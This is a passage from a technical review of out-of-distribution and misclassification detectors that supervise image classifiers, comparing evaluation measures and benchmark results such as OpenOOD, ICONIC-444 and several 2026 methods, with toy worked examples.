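| OOD images missed at 95% false rejections | 0.22% |
| Coverage at which accuracy returns to 91.9% | 22.6% |
| Highest coverage with no OOD images accepted | 0% |

The AUROC looks respectable, but the results in the other rows are worse. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the supervisor also has to reject about 57% of the familiar ones. To restore the original accuracy, it has to reject 77% of all images, while a perfect OOD detector would need to reject only half. The risk-coverage curve also shows mistakes among the predictions with the lowest anomaly scores, which can't be seen from the AUROC.

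A second supervisor, which uses only the camera image, achieved a perfect AUROC of 1 on both simulated driving cases. City streets were the harder test, because their scores were much closer to those of motorways than the fog scores were. The last measure was better for city streets, at 62% compared with 50% for fog, only because their test set had a larger share of familiar images. When a supervisor separates the images perfectly, this measure equals that share.

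Henriksson and colleagues demonstrated the framework on only three of its six cases. None of the seven measures is broken down by class, so a test of class-specific thresholds would have to add per-class results.

### Scoring the network and supervisor together

Weiss and Tonella argue that a network's accuracy on rejected inputs is irrelevant, because the system never uses those predictions. They measure accuracy only on accepted inputs and report it with the acceptance rate (coverage). In their tests on corrupted handwritten digits, the network alone was 76% accurate. With thresholds set to reject about 10% of ordinary inputs, most supervisors based on the network's uncertainty raised accuracy on accepted inputs to over 95%.

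They also combine the two figures in an S-score, the harmonic mean of supervised accuracy $A$ and acceptance rate $\Delta$:

$$S_1 = \frac{2A\Delta}{A + \Delta}$$

In the 1,000-input example, supervised accuracy is 90.7% and the acceptance rate is 79.4%, which gives an S-score of 0.85. Accepting every prediction gives 76% accuracy, an acceptance rate of 100% and an S-score of 0.86. By this measure, the system does better without the supervisor, although it would then act on 240 wrong predictions instead of 74.

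The paper also defines a weighted version of the score, with the weight set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, which gives more weight to accuracy, the score is 0.88 with the supervisor and 0.80 without it. The choice of $\beta$ therefore determines which scores higher, and designers have to base it on the consequences for their own system.

### How the rejection rate changes a comparison

Two supervisors can look equally good at a low rejection rate and very different at a higher one. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* by comparing ODIN with GradBP, which measures how strongly the network would have to change if training continued on the new input. They used two networks that classify internet traffic from the direction and size of data packets. One separates malicious from harmless traffic, and the other recognises eight types of application.

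| Task | Share of inputs rejected | Accuracy of accepted, ODIN | Accuracy of accepted, GradBP | Unknown traffic caught, ODIN | Unknown traffic caught, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | 10% | 79% | 79% | 31% | 30% |
| Malicious or harmless | 30% | 87% | 93% | 66% | 82% |
| Malicious or harmless | 50% | 87% | 99% | 75% | 98% |
| Eight applications | 10% | 79% | 78% | 21% | 20% |
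| Eight applications | 30% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 59% |
| Eight applications | 50% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 84% |

At a rate of 10%, GradBP and ODIN perform nearly equally on both tasks. At higher rates, GradBP is clearly better on the first task and ODIN on the second. Comparing them at a single low rate would have missed both differences.

The limit is partly due to arithmetic. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the inputs in the first task were unknown traffic, so a supervisor that rejects 10% of all inputs can catch at most 40% of it. The overall rejection rate is also hard to set in practice because it depends on how much unknown traffic arrives. A designer who doesn't know that amount can still set the false rejection rate on familiar data.

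The averages also don't show which mistakes remain. At its most accurate setting on the first task, ODIN let through 661 unknown samples. The network labelled 659 of them harmless, the worst possible label for a system meant to find malicious traffic.

### OOD inputs or wrong predictions?

Most of these measures require the researcher to decide which inputs a supervisor should reject. Guérin and colleagues want it to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is OOD. To test OOD detection as a substitute, they simulated a perfect OOD detector from the known labels and ran it in 54 experiments, pairing 27 OOD sets with two networks. In the 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of wrong predictions. It caught a smaller share with altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

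The share of wrong predictions that a perfect OOD detector would catch depends heavily on the mix of inputs. In the 1,000-input example, it would catch 200 of 240, or 83%. If only 1% of inputs were OOD and the network misclassified 5% of the rest, it would catch 17%. For a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, OOD results are therefore weak evidence of how well a supervisor would catch most of the system's mistakes.

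Guérin and colleagues also compared six supervisors and found that they ranked differently at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting OOD inputs. The box method of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of wrong predictions by a clear margin, but it didn't stand out as much on OOD inputs. The other five used the thresholds that gave the best possible F1 score. A designer couldn't calculate those thresholds in advance, so the comparison shows the best these five could achieve.

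Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They note that researchers on misclassification, OOD inputs, uncertainty and selective prediction mostly say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but use different tests and rarely compare their methods. OOD research often tests only new classes. Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, adds corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data. Plain MSP did best overall on FD-Shifts.

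Even in this benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues make an exception when testing new classes. They remove misclassified familiar inputs so that the result measures only how well a supervisor handles the new classes. In the 1,000-input example, this would leave 960 inputs and lower the selective risk from 9.3% to 6.5%. That is reasonable for studying one kind of failure, but the lower figure does not describe the whole system.

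There is a strong case for judging supervisors by how well they detect wrong predictions, but it isn't always clear which predictions are wrong. Guérin and colleagues call this target unambiguous, yet they also ask whether a very heavily corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog. If people can't agree on the answer, they can't say whether the prediction is wrong. There may also be good reason to reject a correct prediction made outside the conditions the system's designers approved.

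Dario and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by basing the test on the information a monitor uses. A monitor that examines only the input can be judged on whether it recognises OOD inputs. One that uses activations or outputs should be judged on whether predictions are correct, because an unusual activation could result from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By this rule, most published tests of activation-based monitors have used the wrong target. Ferreira and colleagues add that such a monitor must still be tested against every threat its system is likely to encounter, since it may catch errors from one source and miss those from another. OOD sets therefore remain useful as test conditions.

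*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for mistakes on familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs. Its version of AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at every coverage level. Adding the second score can never make this measure worse, because its threshold can be set to reject nothing. But in use, the designer has to choose the thresholds without seeing the test answers, so the measure gives an upper limit on performance.

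### Flawed test sets

Some OOD sets contain objects from the network's own classes, as TinyImageNet does for CIFAR-10. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD set show such familiar objects, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. A supervisor that detects every true OOD image will still appear to miss 19% of the set, and its AUROC can't exceed 0.90 unless it responds to something other than the objects.

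Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by having two people independently check which images were OOD for ImageNet. Guérin and colleagues reply that this doesn't make the test representative, because images that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a network.

Another flaw is tuning a supervisor on the OOD data used to test it. Meiri and colleagues included a network with an extra "unknown" class, trained on examples from the same collection of unknown traffic that they used in the test. On the task with eight applications, this network caught 54% of the unknown traffic while rejecting 12% of all inputs. ODIN and GradBP caught about 20% at a rejection rate of 10%. Much of this lead may come from the training examples, and it could disappear on a new kind of traffic. A fairer test would train or tune on some OOD collections and report results only on others, including kinds of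 shift not used in tuning.

Similar images in the training and test sets can also make results look too good. Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a system that finds runways in aerial images. Pictures of the same runway look much alike, so the team split the data by runway, with 22 runways for training, five for validation and 79 others for testing.

Good supervisors are hard to tell apart on easy datasets. Two methods with an AUROC of 1 in fog may perform very differently in rain. CIFAR-10 is also easy for class-specific thresholds because each of its ten classes has plenty of calibration data. Testing on it can't show how well the thresholds work when a network has 1,000 classes and some have only 20 examples each.

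## Do these methods detect out-of-distribution inputs better than softmax and other detectors?

Sometimes they do. On the usual photograph benchmarks, scores that use class statistics of the activations often do worse than the maximum softmax probability, but on images from an industrial sorting machine, one of them does better than every other detector it was compared with. The ranking changes with the network, and few researchers have tested whether separate thresholds for each class would change it.

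### The rival scores

ODIN divides all the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, and changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability. Changing the input tends to raise that probability more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The temperature alone can't separate the toy network's teapot from its cat, because both pictures have the same gaps between their logits, and dividing by the same constant keeps those gaps equal.

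Two simpler scores skip the softmax normalisation. One is the negative of the largest logit. The other, energy, uses all the logits but almost equals the first when one logit dominates (−10.003 instead of −10 for the toy cat).

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's penultimate-layer activations to those of the $k$-th closest training example. It ignores the training labels, so it measures how close the input is to training examples of any class rather than to those of its predicted class.

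ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the penultimate activations, recompute the logits and then usually apply the energy score. ReAct cuts off every activation at a shared limit, because unfamiliar images often produce abnormally large ones. The limit is a percentile of the activations from familiar images. ASH sets an image's smaller activations to zero, and one version also scales up the rest. SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies each by $e^r$, where

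$$r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{h_j > P_p} h_j}$$

and $P_p$ is a chosen percentile of the image's own activations. An image that activates many units moderately gets a larger $r$ than one that activates a few units strongly.

None of these scores uses class statistics. The table shows them for the toy network, with a limit of 7 for ReAct and the two largest activations in SCALE's denominator. Higher energy means the input is less familiar. For the last column, the training set is assumed to consist of typical cats and trucks.

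| Input | Activations | Energy | Energy with ReAct | Energy with SCALE | Distance to nearest training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 5, 5, 4, 2 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −49.5 | 0 |
| Typical truck | 1, 1, 2, 10 | −10.0 | −7.0 | −32.1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 4, 4, 2, 0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −27.9 | 3.2 |
| Kite | 10, 0, 4, 2 | −10.0 | −7.1 | −31.4 | 7.1 |

Energy alone does not detect the kite. ReAct does, but any single threshold that rejects the kite also rejects the typical truck, whose one large activation is normal for trucks. A supervisor with separate thresholds, which rejects "cat" predictions with scores above −9 and "truck" predictions with scores above −6, handles all four pictures correctly. Class-specific thresholds could therefore also help scores that contain no class statistics, although one clipped unit matters much less in a real network with hundreds of units. Guarrera and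 colleagues tested separate thresholds with energy, but not with ReAct, ASH or SCALE.

### The standard photograph benchmark

Developers of new methods choose their own networks and test images, so a common benchmark gives better evidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used existing networks for ImageNet. Some members of the team had helped develop ReAct, the nearest-neighbour score and ViM (which combines energy with the residual), so the comparison isn't completely independent, but the code is public.

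For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, the team sorted the sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so ImageNet's near sets are harder by definition.

The table gives the AUROC for three of the four training sets. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

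| Score | Class statistics | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | no | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Largest logit | no | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | no | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
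| Nearest neighbours | no | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | no | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | no | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | no | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| OpenMax | yes | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.803 | 0.902 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | yes | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | yes | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
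| Gram matrices | yes | 0.587 | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.617 | 0.797 |

The Mahalanobis detector and Gram matrices do worse than MSP in every column. In earlier tests by Sastry and Oore, Gram matrices detected over 99% of one set of scenes. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of images, since Zhang and colleagues left out several popular sets whose obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

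ASH is the best score on ImageNet but one of the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest neighbours do well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on near images for ImageNet. Nothing in the table beats MSP on near images for ImageNet-200. Methods with adjustable settings had a small advantage because the team tuned them on unfamiliar images. These images showed different classes from the test images, but the ones for ImageNet came from the same collection as one of the far sets.

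### Why subtracting a background distance helps

The relative Mahalanobis score uses the same class means and shared covariance as the ordinary one, but on near images for ImageNet its AUROC is 0.770 instead of 0.554. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to the whole training set without labels:

$$s(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

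Suppose cats have a mean of −3 on the first feature and trucks a mean of 3, while both have a mean of 0 on the second. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 on both features. If the classes are equally common, the variance of the whole training set is 10 on the first feature and 1 on the second.

| Input | Mahalanobis | Background | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
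| Truck-like, but unusual on the second feature (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Halfway between the classes (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The subtraction keeps deviations on features that distinguish the classes and removes the rest, most of which softmax also ignores. The class-based score therefore improved by becoming more like a classifier's output and losing information that was supposed to be the advantage of using activations. That information seems to have been mostly noise for these photographs, though it could be valuable for other inputs.

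### Changing the network or the familiar images

Changing how a network is trained can improve detection as much as using a better score. On ImageNet, training with AugMix, which alters the training images, raised ASH's AUROC on near out-of-distribution images from 0.782 to 0.822 and MSP's from 0.760 to 0.775. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours, the best score for an ordinary network, reached 0.906 on near images. The best training method that used no unfamiliar images reached 0.927, and one that used them reached 0.948.

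Two transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but they were no better overall at OOD detection. ReAct and ASH did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis score did better.

Zhang and colleagues also added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of familiar classes to the set that a detector should accept. For most detectors, the AUROC on near images for ImageNet then fell by more than 10 points. MSP's fell from 0.760 to 0.608. These drops may overstate the problem, because the network classified only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, so many of the rejections that lowered the AUROC would have stopped wrong predictions.

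### A sorting machine reverses the ranking

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. A camera photographed nuts, grains, glass, stones and other objects in free fall against a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, and every image shows a different object.

The team set up four classification tasks, with 7 classes of almonds, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, and 324 of undamaged food. It trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer three times each on every task, reaching accuracies between 93% and 96%. The near out-of-distribution images show other foods, and the far ones show non-food objects. Two easier groups contain unrelated photographs and artificial images that imitate problems such as camera failures.

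The table gives the share of OOD images that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images. The last column gives the average share at 99% acceptance, which the team considers more realistic because rejecting 5% of good products is usually too expensive.

| Score | Near (%) | Far (%) | Unrelated photographs (%) | Artificial images (%) | Average (%) | Average at 99% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
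| Gram matrices | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 26.9 | 44.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
| OpenMax | 44.1 | 36.4 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 71.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 48.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 | 34.9 | 48.7 |
| ReAct | 60.5 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 70.5 |
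| SCALE | 60.9 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 71.4 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 54.4 | 71.0 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Gram matrices rank first here in every column, though they rank near the bottom in OpenOOD. The methods came from the OpenOOD library, so different code probably doesn't explain the reversal. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to the images, in which objects of one class look much alike under constant lighting. Their activations therefore form compact groups that are easy to describe statistically. ImageNet photographs vary far more within a class, and researchers developed ReAct, ASH and SCALE largely on ImageNet. This explanation is plausible, and the team's analysis of the activations supports it. Krumpl also co-developed one of the 22 detectors, which did not rank first.

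*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeated the four tasks while testing a new method. With ResNet-18, Gram matrices again had a higher AUROC than nearest neighbours on every set of unfamiliar images.

Even the best detector, Gram matrices with ResNet-18, made strange mistakes in the almond task. It accepted 93% of rye flakes, which look similar to some almond products, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

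OpenMax's performance can depend heavily on the threshold. At 95%, OpenMax was about as good as the Mahalanobis detector, but at 99% it missed 71% of the OOD images instead of 49%. These results all use one threshold for all classes. The dataset would suit a test of class-specific thresholds, because even the 324-class task averages 100 validation and 300 test images per class.

### The size of the activations as a hidden confidence score

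A supervisor gains little from activations that only repeat what the softmax probabilities already show. One overlap is in the activations' overall size. Many networks produce larger activations for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this size is a kind of classifier confidence.

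Their argument starts from a simplified classifier hidden in the layer. It replaces every positive weight with 1 and every other weight with −1. If $b_{k,i}$ is the simplified weight from unit $i$ to class $k$, the hidden logit of class $k$ is

$$\psi_k = \sum_i b_{k,i}\, h_i$$

Suppose that every active unit has a weight of 1 for the predicted class and that all units with a weight of −1 are off. The hidden logit is then just the sum of the activations, which is one measure of their size (the $\ell_1$ norm, $\|h\|_1$). In general, the two differ by at most

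$$0 \le \|h\|_1 - \psi_k \le \max_i |h_i| \cdot \sum_i |\operatorname{sign}(h_i) - b_{k,i}|$$

where the sign is 1 for an active unit and −1 for any other.

In the toy network, only the first two units have positive weights for "cat". A cat with activations 5, 5, 0 and 0 has a hidden logit of 10, and its activations sum to 10. The typical cat, with activations 5, 5, 4 and 2, has a hidden logit of 4 but a sum of 16, so the two are not equal. Park and colleagues argue that training brings the two values closer together in real networks, and they observed this in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

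A ResNet-18 trained with random labels still produced larger activations for its training images than for unfamiliar images, but one trained with the same label for every image didn't. The difference carried over to new images like those in the training set only when the labels grouped related images. So the size of the activations depends on the network having learned to tell images apart, but not on any particular set of classes.

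Scores such as GHOST and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance depend partly on the size of the activations, so part of any gain over MSP may come from a confidence signal that the largest logit or energy would also capture. In the toy network, the activations add up to 16 for the cat, 16 for the kite and 10 for the teapot. Size is therefore enough to detect the teapot, as energy also does, but detecting the kite requires the pattern of activations. Müller and Hein improved detection after removing all length differences, which is fairly good evidence that the pattern carries information that size does not.

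### Class statistics or class thresholds?

OpenOOD and *ICONIC-444* compare complete detection scores, so neither shows how much class statistics contribute. In a direct test of this with the range monitor TERMon, class-specific ranges helped against one type of attack but not with faulty weights.

*MahaVar* (2026) describes a related method that extends Mahalanobis++ by adding the variance of an input's distances to all the classes. A familiar input should be close to one class and far from the others, so its distances should vary a lot. In the paper's own ImageNet tests, the method outperformed Mahalanobis++ on all three networks. It had the best overall results on two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, but was only competitive on a ResNet-50. This suggests that the distances to the other classes contain useful information beyond the distance to the nearest one.

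There is even less evidence on class-specific thresholds. Guarrera and colleagues isolated the effect of these thresholds for seven scores and found no consistent gain in detection. No study seems to have done the same for GHOST, DROOD, Gram matrices or range violations, although these scores are the most relevant to an activation supervisor.

An earlier test, in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019), used output scores from ResNet-18 networks trained on half the classes of ImageNet and half the classes of Places, a large set of scene images. It took its class-specific thresholds from DOC, a method developed for text. DOC replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, which turns that class's logit into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other logits. It rejects an input only if every class's output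 is below that class's threshold.

The team also applied class-specific thresholds to ordinary softmax networks, which separates the effect of the thresholds from that of the sigmoids. The table gives the AUROC first with a single threshold, then with one for each class.

| Network | Random noise | Images from the other collection | Unused classes of the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, softmax | 0.976 / 0.975 | 0.823 / 0.825 | 0.785 / 0.786 |
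| ImageNet, sigmoids | 0.998 / 0.951 | 0.737 / 0.665 | 0.698 / 0.648 |
| Places, softmax | 0.758 / 0.759 | 0.604 / 0.604 | 0.589 / 0.589 |
| Places, sigmoids | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.636 / 0.635 | 0.639 / 0.637 |

Separate thresholds made almost no difference except with sigmoids on ImageNet, where they made detection clearly worse. One possible reason is that DOC accepts an input if the output for any class, not just the predicted one, exceeds that class's threshold. Suppose an unfamiliar animal gets an output of 0.6 for "cat", which has a threshold of 0.8, and 0.3 for "lynx", which has a threshold of 0.2. The "cat" threshold would reject it, but DOC accepts it because its "lynx" output is above the threshold. With 500 classes, an unfamiliar input has many chances to exceed a threshold.

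The result is therefore weak evidence against thresholds for the predicted class, and it doesn't involve activation statistics. The AUROC also doesn't show whether separate thresholds made false rejections more even across classes.

### New claims from 2026

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) explains why scaling methods fail on many modern networks. SCALE's ratio $r$ is at least 1 when no activation is negative, but eight of the ten leading ImageNet networks the paper lists allow negative activations in the penultimate layer. If the activations are 5, 1, −1 and −4, they add up to 1 and the two largest add up to 6, so $r$ is only 0.17. If the last activation is −7 instead, $r$ becomes negative and SCALE shrinks the activations instead of enlarging them.

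Their own method, RAS, keeps only the order of an image's activations. It replaces the largest with the average largest activation of familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, then computes a score such as energy. In the toy network, averaging the sorted activations of the typical cat and truck gives 7.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The cat logit is then 11 for both the cat and the teapot but 9 for the kite. RAS can therefore detect an unusual pattern of activations, but it discards their overall size.

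The table gives the developers' own results as AUROC averaged over near and far out-of-distribution sets. The ASH column is for the version that also scales activations.

| Network | Training set | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.866 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.838 |
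| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.326 | 0.601 | 0.833 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.809 | 0.269 | 0.652 | 0.849 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.227 | 0.686 | 0.815 |

SCALE is best on the ResNet-50, but RAS is more consistent and needs no tuning. ASH falls far below 0.5 on three networks, where it tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. RAS does well without class labels, so a supervisor can benefit from typical activations without knowing what is typical of each class.

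*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information that is lost when a network computes its penultimate activations. Many image networks produce each of these activations by averaging a channel over all positions in the image. A channel with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 and one with values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 both average 2, although their maxima and spreads are very different. DAVIS either replaces the average with the maximum or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to it, then passes the result to an existing out-of-distribution score.

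In the developers' tests on five far out-of-distribution datasets for ImageNet, the version with the standard deviation and nearest neighbours missed 37% of unfamiliar images on Swin-B, compared with 69% for nearest neighbours alone and 61% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). On a ResNet-50, the gain over SCALE was much smaller, at about 8% fewer misses.

Hassan and colleagues also include CARef and CADRef, two scores based on class-aware statistics of the activations. CADRef had the highest AUROC on Swin-B apart from DAVIS, at 0.888 compared with 0.818 for MSP. On ConvNeXt-B, CARef reached 0.902, compared with 0.743 for MSP and 0.881 for SCALE. These results are encouraging for class-based methods on modern networks, but Hassan and colleagues copied the CARef and CADRef figures from the paper that introduced CADRef instead of rerunning the methods.

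The two sets of results also differ for the same type of network. On ConvNeXt-B, the scaled version of ASH has an AUROC of 0.860 in the *DAVIS* tests and 0.269 in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. The choice of images can't explain this gap. Guglielmo and Masana averaged over two near sets and three far sets, and ASH averaged about 0.85 on the same three far sets in the *DAVIS* tests. With that result on the far sets, even an AUROC of zero on both near sets would have given an average of about 0.51. The teams must have used different trained weights or settings, and either can apparently affect the results more than the choice of score.

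### How well has the network learned?

Roady and colleagues found that scores based on the output depended strongly on the classifier's accuracy. Their ImageNet network was 78% accurate on its own classes, and their Places network only 55%. In detecting images from the other collection, MSP had an AUROC of 0.823 with the ImageNet network and 0.604 with the Places network. The Mahalanobis distance did better with the Places network (0.693) than with the ImageNet network (0.592). ODIN reached 0.906 with the ImageNet network but was no better than chance with the Places network. The two networks differed in their images as well as their accuracy, but the results suggest that activation statistics may be most useful when the network's own confidence is unreliable.

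In their 2021 paper, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and tested two supervisors, MSP and OpenMax, every ten epochs, with TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar set. They trained each network once with ordinary training, once with altered copies of the images, and once with altered copies plus a changing learning rate. The table gives the AUROC at the most accurate point of each run.

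| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | MSP | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ordinary | 86.1 | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| VGG16 | altered copies | 91.2 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16 | altered copies, changing rate | 92.0 | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| DenseNet | ordinary | 89.8 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet | altered copies | 93.1 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet | altered copies, changing rate | 94.6 | 0.875 | 0.860 |

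AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy during training. OpenMax was better than MSP in five of the six cases, but usually by less than the gain from better training. The team tried 1,000 combinations of OpenMax settings at one point in training and used the best combination at all the other points, so OpenMax might have done better if it had been retuned at each one.

But the most accurate networks missed more unfamiliar images at a very strict threshold. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, which makes the network overconfident, and partly to the overlap between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. OpenMax on the most accurate DenseNet also detected none of the unfamiliar images at a false rejection rate of 5%, despite its AUROC of 0.860. This is probably because more than 5% of the familiar images shared the highest anomaly score, which would leave no usable threshold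 at that rate. Engineers therefore need to retest the supervisor, and probably reset its thresholds, whenever they retrain the network.

### Rejecting pixels in street scenes

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested a supervisor that compares each pixel with its predicted class. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes. For each class, they computed a mean and covariance from up to a million correctly classified pixels. At run time, the supervisor measures each pixel's Mahalanobis distance to its predicted class and rejects the pixel if the distance exceeds a limit shared by all classes.

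Each class can have its own covariance matrix here because the statistics describe the network's 19 outputs instead of hundreds of hidden activations. A covariance matrix for 19 outputs has only 190 distinct entries. However, the supervisor can't use information that the network loses before the output.

The team tested the networks on Cityscapes and on driving scenes from other places in Germany, the United States and Israel. It measured risk as one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class divided by the number that either belong to it or receive its label. Its example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half the pixels still labeled. Even on Cityscapes, the networks start with an average risk of about 18% to 20%, so the supervisor has to reject some pixels. Rejecting distant pixels greatly reduced the risk,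 including on scenes from the other datasets, but left fewer pixels labeled.

The study measures the trade-off between risk and coverage but doesn't compare the distance with softmax, so it doesn't show which is better at choosing pixels to reject. A supervisor could also meet the study's coverage requirement while failing badly on small classes. If pedestrians make up 1% of the pixels, it could reject every one of them and lose only one percentage point of coverage. Scaling distances by each class's own covariance makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

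## Do they detect misclassified and adversarial inputs?

Distance from the predicted class usually detects misclassified familiar inputs less well than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Activations are more useful for detecting adversarial inputs, although the best results come from detectors trained or tuned on the same attacks used to test them.

### Between two classes

An OOD input may be far from every class, but a misclassified input from a known class often lies between two classes, so its activations can look fairly typical of the class the network wrongly assigns it.

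Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that a supervisor monitors two independent, normally distributed features. Cats have means of 0 and 0, dogs have means of 4 and 0, and every standard deviation is 1. Because both classes have the same spread, the odds of cat against dog depend only on the difference between the squared distances to the two class means:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{dog})} = \frac{D^2_{\text{dog}} - D^2_{\text{cat}}}{2}$$

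The network labels all three of these inputs "cat". The last column assumes that the input really is a cat or a dog.

| Input | Squared distance from cats | Squared distance from dogs | Chance that "cat" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the classes (1.9, 0) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 40% |
| Unusual cat (0, 3) | 9 | 25 | 0.03% |
| OOD input (0, 6) | 36 | 52 | 0.03% |

A supervisor that rejects inputs with squared distances above 5.99 accepts the doubtful first input and rejects the second, which is almost certainly a cat. It rejects about 8% of the dogs labelled "cat" and 4% of the correctly labelled cats. If it instead rejected the inputs with odds closest to even, it would catch 69% of the mistakes at the same false rejection rate. But it would accept the OOD input, which has the same odds as a perfectly typical cat.

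In a softmax network, the log of these odds is the difference between the two logits, called the margin. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, MSP depends only on the margin. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) uses the margin as an error score, alongside MSP, entropy and energy.

Trust Score, which *ShiftGuard* describes, also considers the nearest other class. It divides the distance to that class by the distance to the predicted class. Here the ratio is 1.1 for the doubtful input, 1.7 for the unusual cat and 1.2 for the OOD input, so the two inputs that the supervisor should reject have the lowest ratios.

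### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. The table gives some of their results for detecting mistakes on familiar inputs.

| Task | Error rate | Average MSP when wrong | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |
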